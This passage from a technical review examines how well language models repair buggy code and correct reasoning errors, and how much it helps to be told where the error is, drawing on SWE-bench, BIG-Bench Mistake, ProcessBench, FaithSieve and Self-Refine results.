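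People also wrote all 640 bugs. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) compares how well eight language models repair such bugs and their own mistakes. The best method repaired up to 65% of the bugs in HumanEvalPack, a set of short faulty programs that the models had not written. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the models repaired at most 11% of their own failed programs. Part of this gap comes from selection, because a model's own failures are on tasks it has already got wrong once. A model that corrects itself faces exactly those tasks, so the AtCoder repair rates probably overstate how often it would succeed, whether or not the retained share also changes.

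*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) gave two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024), a mixture of correct and incorrect C++ contest programs. Unlike the AtCoder models, these models had to decide whether a program needed repair. They received no test results and had to look for bugs in repeated rounds. When Gemini rewrote the whole file each round, with randomness switched off, a round repaired a wrong version 10.1% of the time in runs that began with a wrong program, and broke a correct version 16.5% of the time in runs that began with a correct one. When Gemini could replace only one block of code per round, the repair rate fell to 2.3% and the breakage rate rose to 29.3%.

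## GitHub issues repaired with and without the right files

A contest program fits in one file, but in a real software project a model has to find the right file before it can fix the bug. SWE-bench Verified tests this with issues from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, Matplotlib and SymPy. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a GitHub issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its patch. The projects have 764 Python files on average, according to *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025).

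Most current systems leave the search to an agent, which is a language model that runs commands and uses their output to decide what to do next. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn project reports that the class `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the argument `store_cv_values`, and attaches a short script that triggers the error. An agent might search the project for the class name, open the file that defines it, run the user's script, edit the code and run the script again. It submits the patch when it judges the work is done.

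The agent therefore gets different help than the Java systems did. A person has already detected the failure and described it, but the agent gets no failing test from the developers, and no external checker decides when it should stop.

### Naming the true files

In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) tested how much it helps an agent to know which files the developers changed. They ran three open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B (2026), GLM-4.7 (2025) and Qwen3.5-35B (2026), each on all 500 tasks under four conditions. In one, the agent received no hint. In two others, a much smaller model searched the project first and passed on its guesses. In the last, the prompt listed the files the developers had changed. The hints were only suggestions, and the agent could still read and edit anything.

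| Model | No hint | Files guessed by Qwen 4B | Files guessed by Gemma 4 E4B | True files | Retained share (no hint against true files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 216 | 239 | 226 | 249 | 87% |
| GLM-4.7 | 187 | 206 | 218 | 233 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 267 | 289 | 293 | 304 | 88% |
| All three (1,500 runs) | 670 (44.7%) | 734 (48.9%) | 737 (49.1%) | 786 (52.4%) | 85% |

The retained share of 85% is higher than almost all the shares from the Java and contest programs. It is a narrower measure, though, because the agent had to find the function and line itself in every condition.

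With the true files, the models solved 230 tasks that they had failed without a hint and failed 114 that they had solved without one, a net gain of 116. A correct hint seems unlikely to spoil so many repairs, and Al Awad and Ivanov ran each condition only once, so most of the 114 losses are probably due to chance. If so, a similar number of the 230 gains are also due to chance.

Some of the remaining gain may come from saved time. A run counted as a failure if it produced no valid patch within 30 minutes, and giving the agent the right files shortened the average run by about two and a half minutes. An agent that would eventually have found the right file on its own could therefore finish a task that would otherwise have timed out.

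The two small models put a correct file first in only 61% to 65% of tasks, yet their guesses, made without human help, brought more than half the benefit of the true files. Compared with a system that has its own search step, only about 50 of the 786 successes depended on someone knowing which files were correct.

Even with the right files, the agent failed in 714 of the 1,500 runs because it either couldn't find the right place within the file or couldn't write the fix.

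Stronger models gain less from being told the files. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) ran the same agent program with GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), which solved 367 of the 500 tasks without a hint and 371 with the true files. The retained share is 99%, and with a single run per condition, the four-task difference is indistinguishable from zero. Without a hint, the agent opened a file that the developers had changed in 99% of tasks, on average at about its second step, so the hint could add very little.

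Automatic hints did not improve repair at this level. Shi and colleagues tested six published localization methods with three 2026 models on SWE-bench Verified and Defects4J. Repair rates fell in 17 of the 18 combinations, by at most 4.45 percentage points, but none of the drops was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Wrong locations did the most harm and, as on PATCHEVAL, were worse than none. On the 106 issues where a method called OrcaLoca listed no correct location, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60% without hints to 48% with them.

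The Defects4J runs also update the Java results. Given a failing test but no location, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a correct file for 98% of the 854 bugs. Shi and colleagues didn't run Defects4J with the true locations, so these runs have no retained share to compare with the older ones.

### Access to the code

A second experiment on the same 500 tasks seems to contradict these findings. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) tested GPT-5-mini (2025) with 61 combinations of files, functions and lines. The model solved 18 tasks (3.6%) with no files and 281 (56.2%) with the right ones. They report that file-level localization improved results 15- to 17-fold. The retained share is 6% (18/281), which would mean that the model depends almost entirely on someone else finding the file.

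The two numbers differ because the prompts contained different information. GPT-5-mini had no tools, so it could not search the project, and it wrote one patch from one prompt. In the condition without files, that prompt contained the issue but no source code, while in the condition with files it included their full text. The comparison therefore changes both whether the prompt identifies the faulty file and whether it includes any of the program's code.

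The second change is enough to explain the result. The prompt asked for patches that quote the existing lines and give their replacements, and a model cannot quote lines it has never seen. The 18 successes presumably came from issues that included the relevant code, or from code that GPT-5-mini remembered from training. A fair test of location would let the model read the project in both conditions but tell it which file is faulty in only one, as Al Awad and Ivanov did.

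Other rows of the same experiment do isolate the effect of locating the error within files. Given the text of the right files, GPT-5-mini solved 281 tasks. Marking the faulty lines raised this to 282, naming the faulty functions and classes raised it to 295, and doing both raised it to 299 (59.8%). The model therefore solved 94% as many tasks with the files alone as it did with the functions, classes and lines also identified.

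More code helped about as much as a more precise location. When Sepidband and colleagues added about seven related files to the faulty ones, without naming any functions or lines, GPT-5-mini solved 303 tasks. For example, the related files helped with a Django bug in which a method wrongly rejected fields that a particular kind of constraint made unique. Given only the faulty file, the model wrote its own imperfect check for uniqueness, but with the related files it found and used a property Django already had for this. However, the model that chose the related files had seen the true location of the error, so they didn't come from a realistic search.

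These effects are small, whereas Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues found that repair rates on the contest programs fell as the error location became less precise. DeepSeek-V3.2 had its reasoning mode off on those programs, which may explain part of the difference. The bug reports may explain more of it, since an issue usually describes the failure in words, while the contest programs came with only an error message and failed tests.

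### Functions and lines

In *A Study on the Impact of Fault localization Granularity*, Townsend, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave a repair system the true location as a file, a function or a line, on a small version of SWE-bench. Giving the function led to the highest repair rate overall, though the best level seemed to vary with the task, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. This fits GPT-5-mini's results, in which functions helped more than lines.

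Their system was a modified version of the one introduced in *Agentless* (2024), which follows fixed steps instead of letting the model direct the search. It picks files, then functions within them, then lines, and finally writes and tests patches. This shows where the search goes wrong. In *RGFL*, Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and found that it ranked a correct file first for 71.4% of issues and in the top three for 90%, but selected exactly the right functions and classes for only 36%.

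Their own method has the model explain what each candidate file or function does and how it might relate to the bug, then ranks the candidates by these explanations. This raised the share of issues with a correct file ranked first to 85%, and the share with exactly the right functions to 69%. In one issue, a user complains that a table exported to HTML ignores the requested number format. Agentless picked two functions that set up HTML output, while the explanations led to a third, `write`, which produces the cells without applying the format.

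Better localization raised the number of solved tasks from 258 to 291. The paper's headline gain of 12.8% is relative, and the gain in percentage points is 6.6. For the 209 tasks that remained, the researchers replaced wrong locations with true ones, one level at a time:

| Level corrected | Unsolved tasks with an error at this level | Solved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| File | 28 | 14 |
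| Function or class | 111 | 29 |
| Line | 175 | 33 |

At most 76 more tasks were solved this way, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's retained share is at least 79% even against files, functions and lines together. The true share is probably higher, because every corrected task also got a second attempt, and some would have succeeded on that attempt without the correction. Precise locations could also mislead the model. Of 70 tasks that still failed when it had the true functions, nine succeeded when it had only the true file. In one of these, the model needed to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the file but overlooked it when the prompt directed it to particular functions.

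Other work also finds that systems locate files more accurately than the relevant code within them. In *BLAgent* (2026), the system is good at finding files but fails most often at choosing the right function (44.6%). The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes a test of one agent with six models from five companies. All six found files more reliably than they covered the important lines.

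The "true" location of a bug is only where one developer chose to make the change. Shi and colleagues compared successful patches for the same SWE-bench issue and found that they changed different lines in 39% of cases and different files in 12%. In a fifth of the tasks, the developers' fix only adds lines, so no existing line is faulty in the usual sense. A model can therefore score badly at localization and still fix the bug, which is one more reason why supplying the location adds so little here.

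### What the bug report gives away

The agents that received no hint could still read the issue, which often reveals where the bug is. The Agentless researchers sorted 300 SWE-bench issues by hand and found that some contained the exact fix, while others were too vague or pointed the wrong way. Designers of repair systems now account for these differences. The system in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) first has a model list every file, class and function that the issue mentions or implies, and check whether the reporter proposes a fix.

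Shi and colleagues read 40 runs without hints, from both benchmarks, to see how the agents began. In all 40, the search started from something a person had written. In 30, the agent searched for a name that appeared in the bug report or failing test. In seven, it went directly to a file that the report or test pointed to, and in the other three it guessed a class name from a test name. But the agents read further in 38 of the runs, and in 13 they changed their first view of where the bug was.

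To measure how much the clues help, Shi and colleagues had an agent rewrite all 500 issues. The agent could see the developers' fix, and its task was to remove direct clues to the location while keeping the description of the failure. They then ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the original and rewritten issues, with different amounts of added help.

| Added to the issue | Original issues | Clues removed |
|---|---|---|
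| Nothing | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| True files | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| True functions and classes | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Functions, classes and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% |

The agent solved 25 fewer tasks when the clues were removed, and giving it the true files restored 20 of them. Without the clues, the agent solved 94% as many tasks on its own as it did when given the true files, down from 99%, so the reporter had done part of what looked like independent localization. The agent did most of it, since it still solved 342 tasks without the clues. The rewriting may also have removed other useful information, in which case losing the clues explains fewer than 25 of the lost tasks.

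Explaining the bug helped more than giving its location. With only the explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna retained 92% of the successes it had with both kinds of help on the original issues, and 84% on the rewritten ones. A model that had seen the fix wrote the explanations. The model was told not to include repair locations or fix instructions, but a good explanation of a bug's cause often implies the fix, so some of the benefit probably came from help with writing the patch.

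Even the rewritten issues include the fact that something is wrong and a description of the symptoms, so the retained shares from SWE-bench don't measure whether a model would have noticed the failure on its own.

### Locations remembered from training

The SWE-bench projects are popular and public, and their bug fixes are public too, so a model may have learned the location of a bug in training. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking models for the path of the faulty file, given only the text of the issue and the name of the project. The best models, including o3 (2025), named the right file 76% of the time.

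A model can get some of these answers right without remembering the bug. The issue may contain the file path, and in the scikit-learn example the user's script imports `linear_model`, which is also the name of the right folder. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, whose code is probably in the training data too. No model got more than 53% right. The 23-point gap between the two sets of tasks suggests that models remember SWE-bench issues, or at least know its 12 projects unusually well.

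The models also seemed to remember some of the fixes. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions developers had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the answers matched the developers' code, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

As with Defects4J, memorised bugs can inflate the retained share. Removing clues from the issue doesn't fix this, because a model may still recognise the bug from its symptoms. GPT-5.6 Luna's 94% on the rewritten issues could therefore overestimate the share it would retain on a project it has never seen.

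By late 2026, the benchmark is of limited use for comparing the strongest models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of why SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably measures frontier coding ability. It also describes a stricter test for memorization, in which people reveal an issue to a model piece by piece and check whether the model gives correct details they have not yet revealed. Inexpensive models now solve most of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash (2026) solved 79% in Shi and colleagues' runs without hints. These figures count patches that pass the tests, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches from earlier models.

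SWE-bench Pro provides a partial check. Its projects have licences that make their use in training less likely, and its fixes involve more files. In the 221 bugs that Shi and colleagues used, developers changed 3.85 files on average, compared with 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified, so a list of the right files should help more. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 111 of these bugs with no hint, 115 with the right files and 119 with the right functions and classes. It therefore fixed 97% as many bugs without a hint as with the files, and 93% as many as with the functions and classes. With one run per condition, gains of four and eight bugs could be chance, but a large benefit from the location would probably have shown up. Nearly half of the bugs remained unfixed even when the agent was given the functions and classes to change.

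## Reasoning traces with the first wrong step marked

The first wrong step in a written-out chain of reasoning corresponds to the faulty line in a program. An overseer who marks that step gives a model about the same help that perfect fault localization gives a repair system.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) is the closest counterpart to the repair experiments. Tyen and colleagues concluded that models failed at self-correction mainly because they couldn't find their mistakes, and that models could correct a mistake once someone had located it. All the models tested date from 2023, so the numbers are out of date.

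### The 2023 traces

The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces, or step-by-step solutions, that Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn generated for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, deducing an order from clues, doing multistep arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). Tyen and colleagues chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on and where mistakes are unambiguous. For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace and marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program labelled most of the traces.

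In one trace, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. Step 4 lists "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa" but leaves out "hypochlorite", so the annotators marked that step as the first mistake. Step 5 still lists all four words in the right order. A trace with a marked mistake can therefore end in a right answer, because the labels apply to the reasoning.

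Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none, and only an exact match counted as correct. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% overall accuracy when it judged each step separately. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.33%, and PaLM 2 Unicorn's best score was 24.65%.

These averages depend heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about every step, it scored 90.67% on the shuffled objects but 10.33% on logical deduction. Closer checking also produced more false alarms. On the bracket task, GPT-4 recognised 98.41% of the flawless traces when it judged each trace as a whole, but only 13.79% when it reasoned about every step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

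PaLM 2 wrote all the traces, so the other four models were tested on finding another model's mistakes. GPT-4's score of 52.87% is therefore only indirect evidence about self-correction. PaLM 2's much lower scores are the direct evidence, though Tyen and colleagues expected them to be biased because PaLM 2 had written the traces.

### Going back to the last good step

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues used a procedure they call backtracking, with PaLM 2 correcting its own traces:

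1. PaLM 2 writes a trace with randomness switched off.
2. The procedure looks up the first wrong step in the labels. If there is no mistake, it leaves the trace alone.
3. If there is one, the procedure removes that step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes the step again with randomness switched on.
4. If the new step is identical to the old one, PaLM 2 tries again, up to eight times in all.
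5. PaLM 2 writes the remaining steps with randomness switched off.

PaLM 2 generates a second continuation from the steps before the error, and its prompt includes neither the wrong step nor a message that it made a mistake. This is close to blind resampling, except that the overseer decides how much of the first attempt to keep. The experiment therefore shows that PaLM 2 can often produce a better continuation, but not that it can work out what was wrong with the first one.

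As a control, Tyen and colleagues ran the same procedure with a randomly chosen location, which could also be "no mistake".

| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
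| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

Across the five tasks, PaLM 2 corrected 403 of 1,524 wrong answers with the true location of the first wrong step and 190 with a random location, or 47% as many. This percentage was lowest on the bracket task (29%), where traces are long and a randomly chosen step is rarely the first wrong one.

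The 47% isn't quite a retained share, because it comes from a random step rather than the model's own best guess. Tyen and colleagues did not test PaLM 2's own guesses, which might have done better or worse than chance. They could have done worse because PaLM 2 often found no error in a flawed trace, and the procedure would then have left the trace unchanged.

The procedure also used the labels to decide which traces to leave alone, so the labels helped it detect errors as well as locate them. Some of the difference between 403 and 190 must come from this. The experiment has no condition in which the overseer reports only that a trace contains a mistake, which would have separated the effect of detection from that of location.

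### When the true location does harm

PaLM 2 lost some right answers even when given the true location of the mistake, because in some traces, like the word-sorting one, the mistake had not affected the answer. Of the 300 logical deduction traces, 45 ended in the right answer but only 6 were free of mistakes, so at least 39 of the right answers came from traces with a mistake. Backtracking redid the reasoning in these traces, and some then ended in a wrong answer.

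Tyen and colleagues found that backtracking on the shuffled objects task corrected 43.92% of the wrong answers and made 6.67% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, backtracking raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 87%. A model that starts at 50% gains 22.0 points and loses 3.3, ending at 68.6%. A model that starts at 99% gains 0.4 points, because only 1% of its answers can improve, and loses 6.6, ending at 92.8%.

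That threshold is very rough, since 6.67% of 45 right answers is only three traces. Losing two traces would put it at 91%, and losing four would put it at 83%. The drop from 99% is probably overstated, because a model that accurate would presumably reach fewer of its right answers through flawed reasoning, and with true labels the procedure leaves flawless traces unchanged.

### The accuracy a locator needs

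In deployment, the error's location would have to come from a fallible source, so Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying accuracy. A locator with 70% accuracy used the true label 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers corrected exceeded the percentage of right answers made wrong once the locator was about 60% to 70% accurate. GPT-4's overall accuracy at locating errors was 52.87%, below that range.

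The threshold is somewhat uncertain. On three of the five tasks, even backtracking from random locations corrected a larger percentage of wrong answers than it lost of right ones. More importantly, comparing the two percentages assumes that the model starts with as many right answers as wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate must be 19 times the loss rate to break even, by Reitich's calculation, but on the shuffled objects task it was less than seven times the loss rate even with perfect labels. For a strong model, this form of backtracking may therefore not improve accuracy, however accurately the errors are located.

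Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, PaLM 2 Otter, to find mistakes, testing it on each of the five tasks after training it on the other four. It beat PaLM 2 Unicorn's whole-trace judgments on four of the five tasks, by between 4 and 23 points, but its best score was 37.67%. This suggests that training on other tasks can improve a locator, though this one remained far below the threshold.

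### Hints that come from the model

Li's decomposition of self-correction seems to contradict the finding that models correct their errors better when told where they are. Three models each attempted 500 of the more complicated problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They then tried to correct their wrong solutions, with and without a hint about which step contained the error.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong solutions | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
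|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat (version not given) | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

Li states that hints hurt all three models, but the table shows that DeepSeek-Chat corrected three more solutions with hints than without. The drop for the other two models is large enough to take seriously.

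The models guessed the error locations in these hints themselves, without oracle information. The two weaker models did worse when they acted on their own diagnosis, much as wrong locations did more harm than none in the repair of security bugs. This doesn't show that a true location is useless in arithmetic. Li does not report how often the guesses were right, so we can't tell whether the models guessed badly or used correct guesses badly.

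The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. Li publishes the correction prompt without a hint, which tells the model to check every step, but not the one with a hint. If the prompt with a hint directed the model to a single step, a wrong guess would have kept it from checking the others.

Li's main claim is an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the strongest model corrects the smallest share of its errors without help. The evidence is thin because DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, made only 30 errors. Three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

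The paradox also has a simpler explanation, which is that each model faced only the problems it had already failed, and a model that solves 94% of all the problems fails mostly on the hardest. Li offers a similar explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", that strong models make fewer slips in calculation and more mistakes in setting up the problem, which are harder to notice on a second reading. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its own errors to calculation, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat, which fits the hypothesis, but a model that can't locate an error may not classify it reliably.

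Up to three rounds of checking and re-solving raised the correction rate to 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only to 20.0% for DeepSeek-Chat. These tests used only solutions already known to be wrong, so the rates don't account for correct answers that the same prompts would have made wrong.

### Finding the error with the solution in view

A model might fail to find an error because it can't solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by showing models the reference solution. They used 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems from the VtG dataset and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder competition problems from PRM800K. The models only had to locate the error, since every solution contained one.

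Giving the models a reference solution helped, but less than one might expect. GPT-4o (2024) identified the first wrong step in 54.49% of the grade-school solutions without it and 63.57% with it. On the harder problems, its accuracy rose from 39.29% to 43.72%. Llama-3.1-405B (2024) gained more, rising from 49.90% to 62.38% on the grade-school problems and from 24.12% to 39.54% on the harder ones. Picking a step at random would have been correct about 18% of the time on the grade-school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

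Locating the error is hard partly because two solutions to the same problem may have little in common. In one case, a student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference solution takes three and needs no unknown, so comparing them line by line doesn't reveal where the student went wrong. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first use the reference to correct the student's solution while keeping the student's method. With this corrected version to compare against, GPT-4o reached 64.57% and 49.40%, and Llama-3.1-405B reached 64.77% and 47.86%.

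The extra step lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-72B (2024), a model trained to solve maths problems, from 45.01% to 19.10% on the grade-school solutions. In one rewrite, it left the student's error in place and added contradictory values of x later so that the final answer matched the reference, even though it could solve the same problem by itself. In general, whether a model could solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would find the error in someone else's solution.

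Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight small models from 2024 and 2025, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, a model saw its own reasoning and the right answer, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points.

The task also requires the model to write a useful hint, which weakens Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's argument that a model that can't correct itself when given the answer surely can't do so without it. A model could understand its mistake but describe it badly, or the filter that removes the answer could also remove the useful part of the hint. The 4.4 points may also overstate self-correction, because the experiment has no condition in which the models try again without a hint, and some second attempts succeed by luck. The points are a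 share of all questions, so for a model that starts at 70% they amount to correcting about 15% of its errors. The result concerns small models, as Igitkhanian and Arakelyan acknowledge, and the oracle never told them where the error was.

### Locating the first wrong step since 2024

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger benchmark, measures how well models locate errors in mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often a model identifies that step in a flawed solution and how often it recognises a flawless one, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

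GPT-4o averaged 61.9, while o1-mini (2024), an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9 and scored 93.2 on the grade-school problems. So within about a year of the PaLM 2 experiments, training models to reason at length had removed much of the weakness on ordinary mathematics.

Checking only the final answer would have missed many of these errors. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on the hardest set. On the hardest set, the first three expert annotators all agreed about fewer than half of the flawed solutions, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators never reached agreement. Experts often disagree about which step is the first wrong one, so requiring an exact match is a strict standard.

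*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) later reported that GPT-5 (2025) found the first wrong step in only 4.8% of flawed grade-school solutions and 7.4% of flawed competition solutions on the same benchmark, probably because of a difference in how steps were counted. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0. In one example, a solution gets the signs of sine and cosine wrong in the step labeled 2. GPT-4 described exactly that mistake but called it step 3, and this was scored as a failure. If GPT-5 also counted from 1, its low scores are weak evidence that it can't locate errors. The benchmark in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) is less exposed to this problem, because a model has to give the right reason for an error as well as its location.

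The remaining weakness is easier to see on harder proofs. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on finding the first wrong step, measured by the same kind of F1, and 75.7 when it graded every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. It scored 89.5 on the easier task of judging whether a whole solution was correct.

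Unlike the 2023 models that raised false alarms, weaker models approved almost every step, so an overseer who relied on one would see few errors flagged. Llama-3.3-70B (2024) scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on these proofs.

The most recent comparison is *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a proof was valid, and how often it was right about both the proof's validity and the first wrong step, if there was one.

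| Model (all 2026) | Olympiad, validity | Olympiad, full verdict | University, validity | University, full verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.29% | 72.29% | 87.00% | 75.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.14% | 71.71% | 77.00% | 64.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.86% | 70.86% | 77.50% | 70.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.14% | 48.00% | 82.00% | 72.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.00% | 53.71% | 76.50% | 61.00% |

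For 56 of the 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected the proof but named the wrong step. Localization therefore still lags behind detection, by 16 percentage points for this model. The comparison probably overstates the ability of current models, because GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, and Pandit and colleagues found that a weaker model's mistakes are easier to catch.

An external checker narrows the gap. The FaithSieve system splits a proof into small inferences and translates the suspicious ones into Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check. It uses Lean's result only if the translation still expresses the original claim. This raised GPT-5.4's full-verdict score on the olympiad proofs from 72.29% to 81.43%. With a looser check on the translations, the score fell to 70.86%, slightly below GPT-5.4 on its own, because Lean then sometimes confirmed a different claim from the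 one in the proof.

Detecting errors is not a solved problem either. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 (2026) at its highest reasoning effort accepted 112 invalid proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, almost always because it was too strict.

### Why the visible error is often the wrong one

Some errors are hard to locate because they only become visible later. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong step can look reasonable given the steps before it and cause an obvious contradiction several steps later. A model that stops at the first step that looks wrong then identifies the contradiction instead of the step that caused it. Srivatsa and colleagues saw the same pattern when a student had misunderstood the question; models tended to place those errors too late.

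The problem grows with the length of the reasoning. On a task of adding up a triangle of numbers, Llama-3.3-70B with an ordinary step-by-step checker scored 99.40% on the smallest triangles and 46.62% on the largest. Performance also depends on the subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) located 80.68% of the errors in grade-school maths solutions but only 44.89% of those in medical reasoning. It also accepted only a third of the flawless medical traces. The researchers had inserted the medical errors deliberately, so natural ones might be easier or harder to find.

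Their remedy is to check whether each step supports the next one as well as whether it follows from the previous ones. The model then rewrites each suspected step to see whether the contradiction disappears. On the largest triangles, this method raised Llama-3.3-70B's score to 56.54%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the medical traces, the method located slightly fewer errors (42.22%) but accepted more of the flawless traces (48.89%).

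### What has changed since PaLM 2

Strong models now find most errors in school mathematics. On olympiad proofs, they give the right verdict, including the location of any error, about seven times in ten. That is above the 60% to 70% that Tyen and colleagues required of a locator, though the tasks differ. It is therefore no longer true in general that models cannot find reasoning errors, but finding them remains difficult in long proofs, in subjects such as medicine, and for smaller models.

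None of these benchmarks measures a retained share, however, because the models only locate errors and don't correct them. A current version of the PaLM 2 experiment would compare backtracking from the actual first wrong step with backtracking from the step the model itself identifies as wrong.

Most of the tests also use other models' mistakes. The exception is the test by Pandit and colleagues, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own solutions as well as the others'. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's low rate on its own work may reflect mistakes that were harder to see rather than blindness to its own errors. GPT-5 caught a larger share of its own errors than Gemini did of its own.

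## Critique-and-revise methods tested without the correct answers

In ordinary use, nobody marks a model's first wrong step, so much of the optimism about self-correction comes from methods in which the model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Four papers from 2022 and 2023 made these methods popular. All four reported improvements, but in each case people had supplied some information about the error.

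### Self-Refine and its results on mathematics

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model's feedback was that the loop is slow and the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, and it rewrote the function that way. The main experiments used no correct answers, but people wrote example feedback for each task, which showed the model what sort of fault to look for.

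Self-Refine barely changed accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems. GPT-3.5 (2022) stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT (2023) went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 (2023) went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to poor error detection, because ChatGPT responded that everything looked good in 94% of its feedback. About 25% of its answers were wrong, so the 6% of feedback that remained could have flagged at most about a quarter of its errors.

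In another version, the model revised only the answers that were wrong. This raised GPT-3.5's score to 68.9%, ChatGPT's to 76.2% and GPT-4's to 93.8%. ChatGPT corrected less than 6% of its errors even when the procedure picked them out, so detecting errors can't be the whole problem. It may still have written that everything looked good, which would have left it nothing to act on.

Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions from mathematics and code optimization. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model misapplied good feedback. At least in this small sample, choosing the wrong fix was therefore a more common problem than mislocating the error.

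### RCI and Reflexion

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, proposed a simpler loop, RCI, in which the model "recursively criticizes and improves" its output. They designed it for operating web pages but also tested it on reasoning questions. In one example, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The model first gives the family's total income as $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. A prompt to find problems with this answer produces the criticism that the total should include everyone's income, and a second prompt produces the correct total of $45,000.

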